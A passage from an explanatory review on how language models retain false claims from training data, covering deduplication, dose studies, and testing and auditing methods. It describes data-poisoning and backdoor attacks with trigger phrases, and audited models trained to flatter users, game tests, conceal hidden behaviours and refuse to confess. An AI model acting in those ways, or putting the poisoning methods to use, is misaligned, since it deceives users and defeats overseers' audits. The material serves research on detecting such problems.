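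Deduplication can also remove the wrong part of a document. Lee and colleagues point out that many documents share the text that credits a source, so deleting repeated passages may delete the attribution and leave the content. A satirical website's standard notice that its articles are invented could be removed from nearly every article in the same way, if it is long enough to count as a repeated passage. Losing the notice may matter less than it seems, since Slocum and colleagues found that even prominent warnings did little to stop models absorbing plausible claims.

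### Why reworded copies get through

Near-copies that survive deduplication still add to the model's memory of the wording. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested this by fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model for one epoch on 100 books it had not been trained on. They inserted a different artificial 100-token passage ten times into each book. They then tried to distinguish these passages from 100 similar ones they had left out, by dividing the fine-tuned model's loss on each passage by another model's loss on it. They report the result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen inserted passage has a lower loss ratio than a randomly chosen omitted one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

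| What the book contained | AUC |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens replaced in all but the original | 0.87 |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens replaced in all but the original | 0.68 |

When the researchers spread the four replacements evenly, the longest run that any two copies shared averaged 41 tokens, below the 50-token threshold. Exact deduplication would usually have left all ten copies in place, and the AUC was still 0.86.

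In a larger study, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much a near-copy counts relative to an exact copy. They trained models on increasing numbers of exact copies and found how many gave the same AUC as a given set of near-copies. Across four models from different developers, a copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. In one of the models, a copy with a random token inserted after every 20 tokens still counted for 0.83.

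When other language models reworded the passages while keeping the meaning, each paraphrase counted for only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, and those that shared more words with the original counted for more. A copy with 15 tokens replaced at random, which destroys the meaning, counted for 0.43. By this measure, the models were remembering particular words in particular places. The models had at most about 3 billion parameters, and the researchers caution that the balance between remembering wording and remembering meaning could differ in larger models trained from scratch.

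They also counted near-copies in SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. The passages they picked still appeared about 1,000 times word for word, and each had about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits. About 2,500 versions per passage at a distance of 20 edits would have survived another round of exact deduplication at 50 tokens. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few details.

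Exact copies help a model memorise a sentence's wording, and they are the easiest text to filter out. Paraphrases add little to the memory of any one sentence, and deduplication is unlikely to catch them. But Allen-Zhu and Li found, using biographies, that rewording lets a model use a fact outside its original sentence. In most of Chang and colleagues' comparisons, reworded facts also faded more slowly than duplicated ones. Deduplication therefore tends to remove exact copies of a false claim, which models learn most narrowly, and leave paraphrases, which generalise best. If a model trained on deduplicated data no longer recites a hoax, a developer can't conclude that it has stopped believing the hoax.

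Some developers use semantic deduplication, which removes documents whose numerical summaries of meaning are very similar. This could catch a paraphrased paragraph, but it probably wouldn't catch a news story, a catering manual and a forum post that share only the assumption that cakes bake at 450°F, because the documents as a whole have quite different meanings.

### How much text it takes to implant a belief

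Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 synthetic documents per claim. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Where it levelled off depended on the claim and the test. With 10,000 documents, the models already gave the false version at high rates on open and multiple-choice questions about subtle falsehoods and events before the knowledge cutoff. Belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents, as did scores on the hardest test, the comparison of full descriptions.

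In these runs, the number of training steps rose with the number of documents. In another set of runs, the researchers fixed the number of steps and varied how many unique documents the model cycled through. For the more plausible claims, they could cut the number of unique documents substantially without reducing the model's belief. For one egregious claim, cutting it from 40,000 to 2,000, which raised the number of passes from one to about twenty, lowered the rate of false answers to open questions from 80% to 50%.

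So 2,000 documents are near the lower limit for belief when the model reads them once, but can be plenty when it reads them twenty times. For a plausible claim, the number of encounters seems to matter more than the number of documents. This counts against the simplest version of the third view, on which repetition should strengthen only the wording. It is limited evidence, though, because 2,000 documents of many types already supply a lot of variety. In Slocum and colleagues' separate test of diversity, paraphrases of a single description taught the model to state a claim but much less often to use it. This suggests that twenty passes over uniform text would not have worked as well.

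Using different kinds of documents also helped, apart from any effect of length. The researchers compared the synthetic documents with plain explanatory passages that stated the false claim directly, and the documents did better even when the total number of tokens was the same. A textbook chapter on ovens or a report on a bakery shows the model what follows from the claim in a particular situation, which a plain explanation mostly leaves out.

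Safety researchers who use synthetic documents to prepare models for their tests found that moderate repetition can even help. They held total training at about 20.5 million tokens and compared one, three, five and seven passes, so more passes meant fewer unique documents. In several experiments, three passes gave the best recall and the largest change in behaviour on later tasks, though nobody has a good explanation for why. They worked mostly with OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and used longer documents than Slocum and colleagues did, about 2,100 tokens on average, so the best number of passes may differ for other models and document lengths.

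The size of the trainable part of the model interacts with training length in a similar way. With a rank-1 adapter, Slocum and colleagues needed ten epochs, or about 400,000 encounters, against 40,000 encounters with a rank-64 adapter. This suggests that a belief does not need much storage. A single direction of change in each weight matrix can hold it, but finding that direction takes much more training. A developer who chooses a small adapter to limit what the model picks up, and then trains for extra epochs to recover performance on the intended task, may lose much of the protection.

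### Effects after a handful of encounters

An ordinary mistake would produce far fewer than thousands of documents. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) added one text at a time to a model's training data. They tested 1,320 texts, ranging from plain facts to scrambled words, each containing one of twelve keywords. One text about hurricanes ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. During ordinary fine-tuning or continued pretraining, the text replaced one of the eight examples in each batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches.

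They then gave the model openings on the same general theme as the keyword, such as "The color of polluted water is", and computed

priming score = average over openings of (probability of the keyword after training / probability of the keyword before training)

After training on the hurricane text, the model sometimes gave vermilion as the colour of polluted water, sand or human skin. The less probable the keyword had been in its training text beforehand, the more it spread to other openings. In models from three families, this spread was marked when that probability was below about one in a thousand and slight when it was above. In the earlier cake example, "450" starts at a probability of 0.02, so it would spread only slightly. A recipe calling for 4,000°F might start below the threshold and spread more.

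Repeating a text in 20 consecutive batches is unusual, so the researchers also tested presenting it once every 20 batches. The link between surprise and spread was already clear after three presentations. This rules out the strictest version of the dilution view, in which a few encounters among thousands of other texts have no measurable effect.

The priming scores reported by Sun and colleagues don't show that three encounters with a text produce a belief. The score is the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, so a word that rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but will still hardly ever appear. If a model trained on a text linking joy with vermilion then calls polluted water vermilion, it has become more likely to use the word but hasn't concluded anything about joy. When Sun and colleagues added sentences that led up to the keyword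 gradually, to make it less surprising, the median priming score in their main model dropped by 75%. When they discarded the largest 8% of the weight changes, it dropped by 96%. The model still remembered the original text in both cases, so memory of a passage and its effect on other contexts must be at least partly separate. The researchers say they don't know the mechanism.

Slocum and colleagues found that improbable claims were the hardest to implant, whereas here improbable words spread the furthest. Both findings can be right, because the larger update that a surprising word causes can affect contexts where it doesn't belong and still be too small to make the model treat the claim as true.

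### Count and share

Adding clean text to training data lowers the share of false statements in it but not their number. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a case in which extra clean text did not prevent an attack. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and hid documents in the data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

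They found the same in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of planted examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. When they packed more planted examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on planted text. If so, a model learns less from ten copies of a claim in one batch than from ten copies spread over ten batches, which is a reason to count its encounters with a claim by updates rather than copies.

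The result concerns a triggered behaviour, which clean text rarely contradicts, so it doesn't give a threshold for belief. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the attack, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the planted text.

If a training set contains contradictory continuations of the same words, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match their frequencies. For example, if three cake recipes give 450°F and 300 give 350°F, a model that couldn't otherwise distinguish them would end up assigning about 1% probability to "450", and adding more correct recipes would lower that further. Retention of a false claim that other text contradicts should therefore depend on how often the claim appears relative to the correct version, as well as on its total number of appearances. For an invented disease that nobody else writes about, the total should matter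 almost alone, as it does for a trigger phrase.

Deduplication can raise or lower the false figure's share of the recipes. If most of the 300 correct recipes are copies of one another and only 20 remain after filtering, but the filter keeps all three false ones because three people made the mistake independently, that share rises from 1% to 13%.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the share directly. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on short texts about 52 well-known facts. One fact was that hockey players hit a puck, which the false versions changed to a ball. The texts imitated five styles, from social media posts to academic writing, and the researchers had removed near-duplicates with MinHash.

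| False examples in the training text | Answers that gave the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21–28% |
| 50% | over 60% in most models |
| 90–100% | 79–91% |

Larger models weren't consistently more resistant to false text. The 3-billion-parameter model was the most resistant, and the largest model gave the false answer most often when nearly all the text was false. Unclear answers became rarer as the share of false text rose, so the models were switching from the true answer to the false one rather than just answering less clearly.

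Removing near-duplicates evidently didn't stop these models from retaining false statements, which fits the argument about rewording. The experiment can't show how much difference the filter made, because the researchers didn't also train on the same text with the duplicates left in. They also didn't include a run without false text. Models this small get some facts wrong anyway, which may account for part of the 21–28% at the lowest dose. Even 10% is a heavy dose, since the training text covered little besides these few facts.

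The answers also depended on the wording of the prompt. In a comparison of ten formats, a sentence to complete and a request for structured output brought out the falsehood when 10% of the examples were false. A plain question did so only at 100%, so a tester who relied on plain questions would have put the threshold far too high. This favours the third view, because a sentence to complete looks more like the training text than a question does. With heavily poisoned data, one model also took on the chatty tone of the social media posts along with the wrong answer.

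### Longer training and early stopping

Training for more steps gives a model more time to learn a claim, but also more time for other text to weaken what it learned. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) examined a model fine-tuned on a mix of facts it already knew and facts it didn't. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it made more errors about things it had known before. Because the harm came late, it looked like overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on other data. The paper therefore recommends early stopping, which means ending training when performance on held-out examples peaks rather than after a fixed number of steps.

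A false statement, like an unknown fact, is something the model would not have produced unprompted. Stopping training early should therefore leave many stray errors only partly learned, after the model has picked up the format and style the developer wanted. Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar delay when they fine-tuned models on information about new people.

But early stopping gives only partial protection. According to the same study, it may work less well when the fine-tuning data cover many tasks that peak at different times, which is the normal case for a commercial assistant. A claim that is too weak to appear in answers may still have gained probability, as Sun and colleagues showed with three presentations. Stopping early also cuts off the later training that would have diluted a claim seen near the end of the shortened run. And it can do little when thousands of documents support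 one falsehood, because the model can absorb the falsehood in a single pass.

With longer training, a model can also largely stop repeating a false figure but still give numbers that are too high. In one experiment in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), models were trained on false Facebook posts saying that 183 people had been charged with deliberately lighting fires. The true number was 24. Researchers asked each model for the number and checked whether its answer exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100, as someone might when deciding how to respond to a problem. Exceeding either threshold counted as a wrong decision. Between training steps 252 and 1,000, the answer "183" fell from 22 of 48 replies to 3, while wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86.

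The false posts caused only part of this result. Comparison models trained on neutral text also drifted upwards, often to 133, a figure they had never been shown, and ended with 68 wrong decisions. The false posts therefore added 18 wrong decisions out of 96 by the end of training. Models trained on corrected versions made 48 wrong decisions. Even so, anyone measuring retention by searching for "183" would have concluded that the models trained on the false posts were forgetting the claim while it was still affecting their decisions.

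### Why the doses can't be lined up

The table puts these experiments side by side.

| Study | Dose | Form of text | Retention measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Web text before and after removing duplicates | Exact and near copies | Verbatim memory, without a prompt |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2 to 900 repeats | Exact copies in web text | Verbatim memory, given the preceding text |
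| Shilov and colleagues, 2024 | 10 copies | One passage with tokens replaced | Familiarity of the wording, from the loss |
| Slocum and colleagues | 500 to 40,000 documents | Varied documents that assume the claim | Belief |
| Sun and colleagues | 3 spaced presentations, or 20 to 40 in a row | One short text | Probability of a keyword in other contexts |
| Souly and colleagues | 100 to 500 documents | Trigger phrase followed by gibberish | Triggered behaviour |
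| Churina and colleagues | 10% to 100% of examples | Short texts in five styles | Recall across question formats |
| *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* | Unknown facts mixed with known ones | Fine-tuning examples | Speed of learning, and errors about known facts |
| *Misinformation Without Triggers* | Up to 1,000 training steps | Social media posts | A recalled number, and decisions based on it |

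The document counts in the second column, 250 for gibberish and 2,000 for belief, are hard to compare because documents vary in length. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. The 2,000 documents at which belief began to emerge in Slocum and colleagues' models totalled about a million tokens. The difference is therefore eightfold in documents but less than threefold in tokens. Neither unit is obviously the right one, since a single synthetic document may assert its claim several times.

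How much each presentation of a text changes the weights also depends on the training setup. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the odd text was one of eight examples in a batch, so it supplied about an eighth of the update. In Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs, a batch held 2,048 sequences, so one passage supplied about a two-thousandth. The learning rate and the adapter also scale the update. Three presentations in Sun and colleagues' setup might move the weights further than hundreds in Chang and colleagues' setup.

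The studies also differ in how much the other training data contradicted the planted text, and in when the models were tested. Nothing in the clean data contradicted the trigger phrase or the artificial passages in the books, while a large part of the pretraining data contradicted the inverse-cube law. Some researchers tested their models right after training on the last planted text, and others after a long stretch of clean data, during which much of the effect could have faded.

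The measures differ most in how small a change they can detect. Training on ten copies of a passage is enough to noticeably lower the loss on it, but would very probably change none of the model's answers, so a study that examined only answers would find no effect.

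## Why questions put to the model can miss what it retained

Most testers can see only a model's answers. If a tester suspects that fine-tuning data contained a false statement, asks the model 300 varied questions and finds no errors, there are several possible explanations. The data may have contained no falsehood, or the model may not have retained it. But the model might also give 450°F as the oven temperature in every cake recipe, and none of the 300 questions asked for one.

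### What 300 clean answers rule out

Let p be the share of prompts, among all those the tester might have drawn, that would bring the claim out. If the tester draws n prompts independently, then

probability of never seeing the claim = (1 − p)^n

If the claim appeared in 1% of the model's answers, the chance that 300 answers would all omit it would be about 5%. A higher rate would make that even less likely, so a tester who gets 300 answers without the claim can say with 95% confidence that it appears in at most about 1% of answers. For a sample of n answers, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

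| Prompts with no sign of the claim | Highest rate still plausible | False answers this allows per million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

Users send a popular model far more questions than any tester does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that this difference alone can make a test miss failures, even if the test questions are typical of real use. A claim that appears in one answer in 10,000 has a 3% chance of appearing among 300 test answers, but would appear about 100 times in a million answers to users.

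The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent and that the tester notices the claim whenever it appears. If the 300 prompts are 30 questions, each worded ten ways, and the model answers all ten versions alike, the tester has only 30 independent observations and the bound rises to nearly 10%. If the tester misses half of the answers that contain the claim, the bound doubles to 2%.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary questions is about cake temperatures, and the model answers all of these with the false figure of 450°F. A tester who draws 300 ordinary questions has a 74% chance of drawing none about cake temperatures. The tester would then correctly conclude that the false figure appears in under 1% of answers, but would miss that the model gives it whenever it is asked for a cake temperature.

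Asking only about cakes solves that problem but leaves a smaller one, because three hundred plain questions about cake temperatures can limit only how often the model repeats the false claim when asked plainly, not how often it does so when writing recipes or oven software or finishing a sentence. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, models repeated the planted falsehood at a much lower dose when given a sentence to complete than when asked a plain question. Training may also have made the claim more probable, but not enough for it to appear in any sampled answer.

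### Looking for a claim nobody has named

A tester who doesn't know the false claim can't ask about it directly, and has to either sample broadly or search for prompts that cause failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawback of each method. Broad sampling shows how common a behaviour is but yields few or no examples of a rare one. Searching produces plenty of examples, but because it favours prompts that cause failures, the results no longer show how common the failures are.

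Their method, RareTrap, combines the two. It turns random numbers into prompts using another language model's vocabulary, so that the prompts come from a fixed distribution. It scores each answer for severity, keeps the prompts with the worst answers, generates variations on them and repeats the process. Suppose it keeps the worst tenth at each of three stages, and 40 of the 200 prompts in the last set produce the target behaviour (these figures are invented). The behaviour's estimated rate is then

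0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 40/200 = 0.0002

Eshra and colleagues used the method to measure overlong and repetitive answers, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. It works because these faults vary in severity, so an answer of 2,000 words is a step towards one of 20,000. A tester looking for an unknown falsehood has no such scale, since a correct answer about bread gives no sign that a question about cake would produce an error. The estimated rates also apply only to the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in actual use.

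In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI instead drew their prompts from real conversations. They cut off users' conversations with an earlier model after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. One was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

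Williams and colleagues describe this approach as replacing the problem of coverage with two others, drawing enough conversations and auditing them with a method sensitive enough to notice the misbehaviour. The second is probably harder for planted claims. A grader can learn to recognise sexual content or a lie about having used a tool. But a cake recipe that says to bake at 450°F looks like any other unless the grader checks the temperature, and on an obscure subject the grader may not know the right answer.

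Outside testers don't have a company's private conversations, but they can at least use WildChat, a public collection of chats, to sample the kinds of questions people ask. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat gave weaker predictions than private conversations did, but they were still informative.

### Claims a model knows but does not bring up

Some models can recall a claim when asked about it directly but don't bring it up in other answers where it would be relevant. Safety researchers ran into this repeatedly when they trained models on synthetic documents to prepare them for alignment tests. The models correctly answered direct questions about the planted material, but then reasoned and acted in the tests as if they had never seen it.

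Writing documents closer in subject to the test sometimes helped a great deal. For example, a general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how a model reorganises a piece of web software, but documents about what European rules require for that specific task would be more likely to. The researchers suspect this is mostly a weakness of smaller models, which link a fact less readily to a new setting.

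Slocum and colleagues found that their models used most planted claims at high rates in practical tasks, but they chose those tasks knowing what the claims were. A tester who knows about the 450°F figure can ask for smart-oven software, while one who doesn't will mostly set tasks unrelated to ovens.

They also measured whether the claim surfaced in answers to questions that ranged from closely related to unrelated. For the false account of how the ALS drug Relyvrio won approval, a closely related question asked how American regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases. A distantly related question was about choosing a career in healthcare policy. An unrelated request for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson contained words that might trigger a mention of the drug, such as "committee" and "voting". Any mention of the drug counted as surfacing, whether or not it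 was accurate.

Mixing in web text and adding a marker to the synthetic documents each made the models mention the planted subject less often, especially on questions less related to it, but still somewhat more often than the original model did. Neither measure weakened belief much, so how often a model brings up a claim unprompted is a poor guide to how strongly it believes the claim.

Ordinary fine-tuning data is more like the mixed text than the synthetic documents alone, because any false statements in it are surrounded by a lot of unrelated material. If a model retains one, it will probably state it unprompted less often than the models in narrow experiments did, so casual conversation is unlikely to reveal it.

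### Asking the model to name what it learned

Asking a model directly what false information it was trained on can fail to reveal it. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked them to identify it. Models trained only on synthetic documents could sometimes name the planted claim, depending on the subject. Adding web text to the training data made this less common, and adding the marker almost eliminated it.

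Even a successful answer could be hard to recognise. The model trained on the Relyvrio story replied that it was difficult to pinpoint exact falsehoods, then listed fields where inaccuracies might occur, starting with medical research, with Relyvrio as the example, followed by technical specifications such as chip designs. The researchers could count this as a success because they knew what to look for, but another reader would have seen a cautious list of fast-moving subjects.

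The researchers then told the models that the information was true and asked the same question. The models named the planted subject about as often as before. They were apparently naming whatever the training had made most prominent, rather than identifying a statement they registered as false. If so, a model will have trouble naming a claim it has firmly retained if training never made that claim prominent.

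Longer questioning worked better. In one test, a second language model, which didn't know the claim, spoke with the fine-tuned model for four turns and tried to help it work out what it had learned. These conversations could accurately identify the claim where a single question had failed.

The models also often stated the planted claim when asked whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs. Slocum and colleagues traced this to the training documents, which described the claims as unexpected discoveries and used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. The question matched that description. They regard this as an artefact of their documents and advise researchers who build models for auditing exercises to check for such shortcuts. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong oven temperature on a web page, is less likely to be described as surprising and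 is usually presented as routine.

### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

Large standard tests can miss retained falsehoods for the same reason that a few hundred questions can. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, describes an experiment by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. The team simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, by inserting medical misinformation written by AI. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical answers, but the most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not identify the poisoned models.

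TechSpot reports that over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information at that dose, and that poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the attack hadn't targeted. The planted text can't account for all of the 7%, because models trained on clean data also get some medical questions wrong.

The false text was a tiny share of the training data but still a large amount of text. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on a version of Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which would cost under $100 to generate. Those articles would make up 0.001% of the training data, or 20 million tokens, about as much false text as Slocum and colleagues normally used to plant a single claim. The study is good evidence that benchmarks can overlook misinformation, but much weaker evidence that a few stray sentences do harm.

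A benchmark could miss retained false claims if they affect few of its questions. Suppose a model trained without the false claims answers 700 of 1,000 medical questions correctly, and training on the claims would make five of those answers wrong. The score would fall from 70% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily arise between two training runs on identical data. A multiple-choice benchmark may also miss errors that appear only when the model writes advice in its own words.

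Han, Nebelung and colleagues, in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, had found a similar pattern by altering a model directly. They changed 1.1% of its weights to insert incorrect biomedical facts, and the model repeated the errors while performing as well as before on other biomedical tasks. A model can have a high average score and still make a few confident errors, because any one question has little effect on the average.

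Oermann's team is developing a different check, which compares a model's output with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the malicious content that poisoned models produced. Nobody has to know the planted claim in advance, but the check can catch it only if the database covers the subject and the model states the claim.

### False alarms

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and find a planted belief where there is none. A model that answers "450°F" may have picked up the figure in pretraining or guessed it. The wording of the question may also have prompted the answer. "Why do professional bakers prefer 450°F?" assumes the claim is true, and a model that tends to accept a question's premise may give reasons for a claim it would have denied if asked neutrally.

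Sutradhar and Roger measured this kind of compliance in an unmodified Qwen3-8B by putting false facts in its prompt. In one test on 80 facts, 30% of its answers followed the false fact, but only 8% did so without naming the prompt as the source. Counting every false answer as belief would have made the measured rate nearly four times as high. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded a model for using such facts without mentioning the prompt. The model mentioned it less often, but they caution that the reward may have taught it only to stop mentioning the prompt.

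Multiple-choice tests are especially prone to false alarms. Some leave out the true answer, so the model can't choose it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the original model picked the planted answer to such questions about half the time, even for egregious claims, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. A question's phrasing and context sometimes gave the answer away. When the options included the truth, a model given an egregious claim only in its prompt still chose the false version about 70% of the time.

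Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a planted claim was true. It scored well on open questions and on multiple-choice questions that included the true answer, but its score dropped when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. Their fine-tuned models held up under the same instruction, which the researchers take as a sign that those models weren't merely pretending.

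One replication of Wang and colleagues' work weakens that inference. A model told to pretend that honey spoils quickly, which is false, scored 100% on all four of their belief tests. It stayed at or near 100% when the prompt also warned of false fine-tuning or stated the true fact. The replication then tried a question that a pretending model might refuse to answer falsely. It fine-tuned a model on the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, then tested models with questions from users who planned to drink it. No model endorsed the idea in more than about 20% of answers, and the model that was only pretending endorsed it most often. The fine-tuned model may not have absorbed such an extreme claim, in which case the test had no real belief to detect.

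These results matter most to researchers who compare methods of planting beliefs. In ordinary use, nobody tells a model to pretend that honey spoils, so a false answer to a neutral question is better evidence that the model retained the claim. Such an answer still doesn't show which stage of training it came from.

### What a reference model corrects

Testers can reduce several of these false alarms by using a reference model trained in the same way but without the claim. They ask both models the same questions and subtract the reference model's rate of agreement with the claim from the other model's rate. Errors from pretraining, lucky guesses and leading questions should affect both models about equally, so they largely cancel out.

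Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the false answer to 20% of 300 questions and the reference model to 16%. Only the difference of four percentage points can be due to the claim, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the claim may have had no effect. At the same two rates, the tester would need about 700 questions per model for the interval to exclude zero.

One reference model may not be enough either, because training runs differ by chance. Jose and Stastny therefore trained four or five models for each condition in their experiment on reward hacking. All four models first trained on documents approving of reward hacking scored as more misaligned than any of the five that weren't. If the documents made no difference, each of the 126 ways to split the nine scores into groups of four and five would be equally likely, so the chance of this exact separation would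 be 1/126, or 0.008.

Outsiders can rarely make the comparison, because they lack the training data. Even with the data, they would have to know which documents to leave out, which is what they are trying to discover. If the developer also hasn't published the model as it was before fine-tuning, another company's model can help a little. If that model also gives 450°F, the figure probably comes from text that both companies collected. If it gives 350°F, almost any difference in the two models' training could be the cause.

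### When questioning does find the claim

Testers who question a model broadly and follow up on what they notice often uncover what someone has planted in it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

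| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success across all models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Openings of replies, which the model had to continue | 51.6% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Raw text for the model to complete | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another language model generated many varied prompts for the agent. Some of the audited models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, the training closest to planting a false claim. With raw text completion, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on these models after the milder training against confession, and in 82.6% after the stronger training. The agent didn't have to read the models' internal activity, and adding tools that read it helped less than the best prompting methods.

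Success depended heavily on how broadly the model was probed. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three methods, they gave no improvement over ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Success also depended on how a model had learned its behaviour. For models that had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confession, average success was only 22.2%, and hardly any tool improved on ordinary chat.

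Repeating an audit mostly finds the same easy cases again, because the chance of success depends on the behaviour. Using chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. On one group of models, it found a bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16. Three runs therefore find the behaviour less often, on average, than the 73% expected if every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success.

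Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a guess about a model's hidden behaviour but hard to find the right guess. One model had a hidden habit of writing code that passed only the given tests. The investigating agent used a tool whose output pointed to competitive programming, but it asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for the specific behaviour. Evidence could also be misleading. When the researchers adjusted models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

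Even when a tester guesses which false claim a model retained, the guess can be hard to check. A tester can confirm that a model flatters people by watching it do so, but to confirm that it learned a wrong oven temperature, the tester must know the right one and whether the model would have given the wrong one without the fine-tuning. AuditBench has a similar problem, because the original Llama model had quirks of its own that the agent could mistake for planted ones.

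The benchmark's planted behaviours are also easier to find than an accidental error would be. Each model has exactly one, instilled through training devoted largely to it, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training may make models easier to audit. Flattery can show up in an answer on any subject, but a wrong fact about a rare disease appears only if a question touches on that disease. A model that learned the fact from a few sentences in a mixed data set has had little training to bring the subject up.

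## What word probabilities reveal

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability that a model completes "Ice hockey players hit a" with "ball" from 0.01% to 2% (invented figures). The false completion is now 200 times as likely, but a tester who samples 50 completions still has about a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). If the model always gives its most probable word, it will answer "puck" every time. The tester would need 149 samples for a 95% chance of seeing "ball" at least once, and could not tell from a single "ball" how rare the word had been before training.

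A tester who can read the model's probabilities needs only one calculation per model, because repeating it would give the same number apart from rounding. The tester supplies the whole sentence, including the false ending, and reads the probability of the last word. The natural log-probability of "ball" would be −9.2 before fine-tuning and −3.9 after.

### Planted canaries and the exposure score

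A log-probability is hard to interpret by itself, since −3.9 may be high for one word and low for another. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues dealt with this by planting a sentence with a randomly chosen detail, which they called a canary, and comparing it with the sentences they could have planted instead. In one test, they added "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. They then computed the probability of the same sentence with every possible nine-digit number and ranked the results from most to least probable. A canary's exposure is

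exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

With a million candidates, the scores are as follows.

| Rank of the canary | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 16.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 |

Each additional point of exposure means the canary's rank has halved. In *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023), Jagielski explains that a model that has memorised nothing places the canary, on average, about halfway down the list, which gives an exposure of about 1. Since the detail was random, an exposure of 10 or more has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring by luck.

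The canary, 281265017, ranked first out of a billion candidates, and the runner-up, which differed by one digit, was about a fifteenth as likely. Yet the canary's probability was only about 1 in 25,000. The most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a tester who asked for the most probable continuation would have received some other number. Carlini and colleagues saw a similar contrast in Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. They inserted a canary 10,000 times among a billion training sequences. It reached an exposure of 10, which put it in the top thousandth of the candidates, but it was still an unlikely output.

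They also tracked exposure during training. On a small part of the news collection, exposure peaked at about the epoch when the loss on unseen text was lowest. Early stopping would have ended training at about the time the canary was most exposed, which is another reason to doubt that early stopping protects against retention.

### Ranking a false claim among its alternatives

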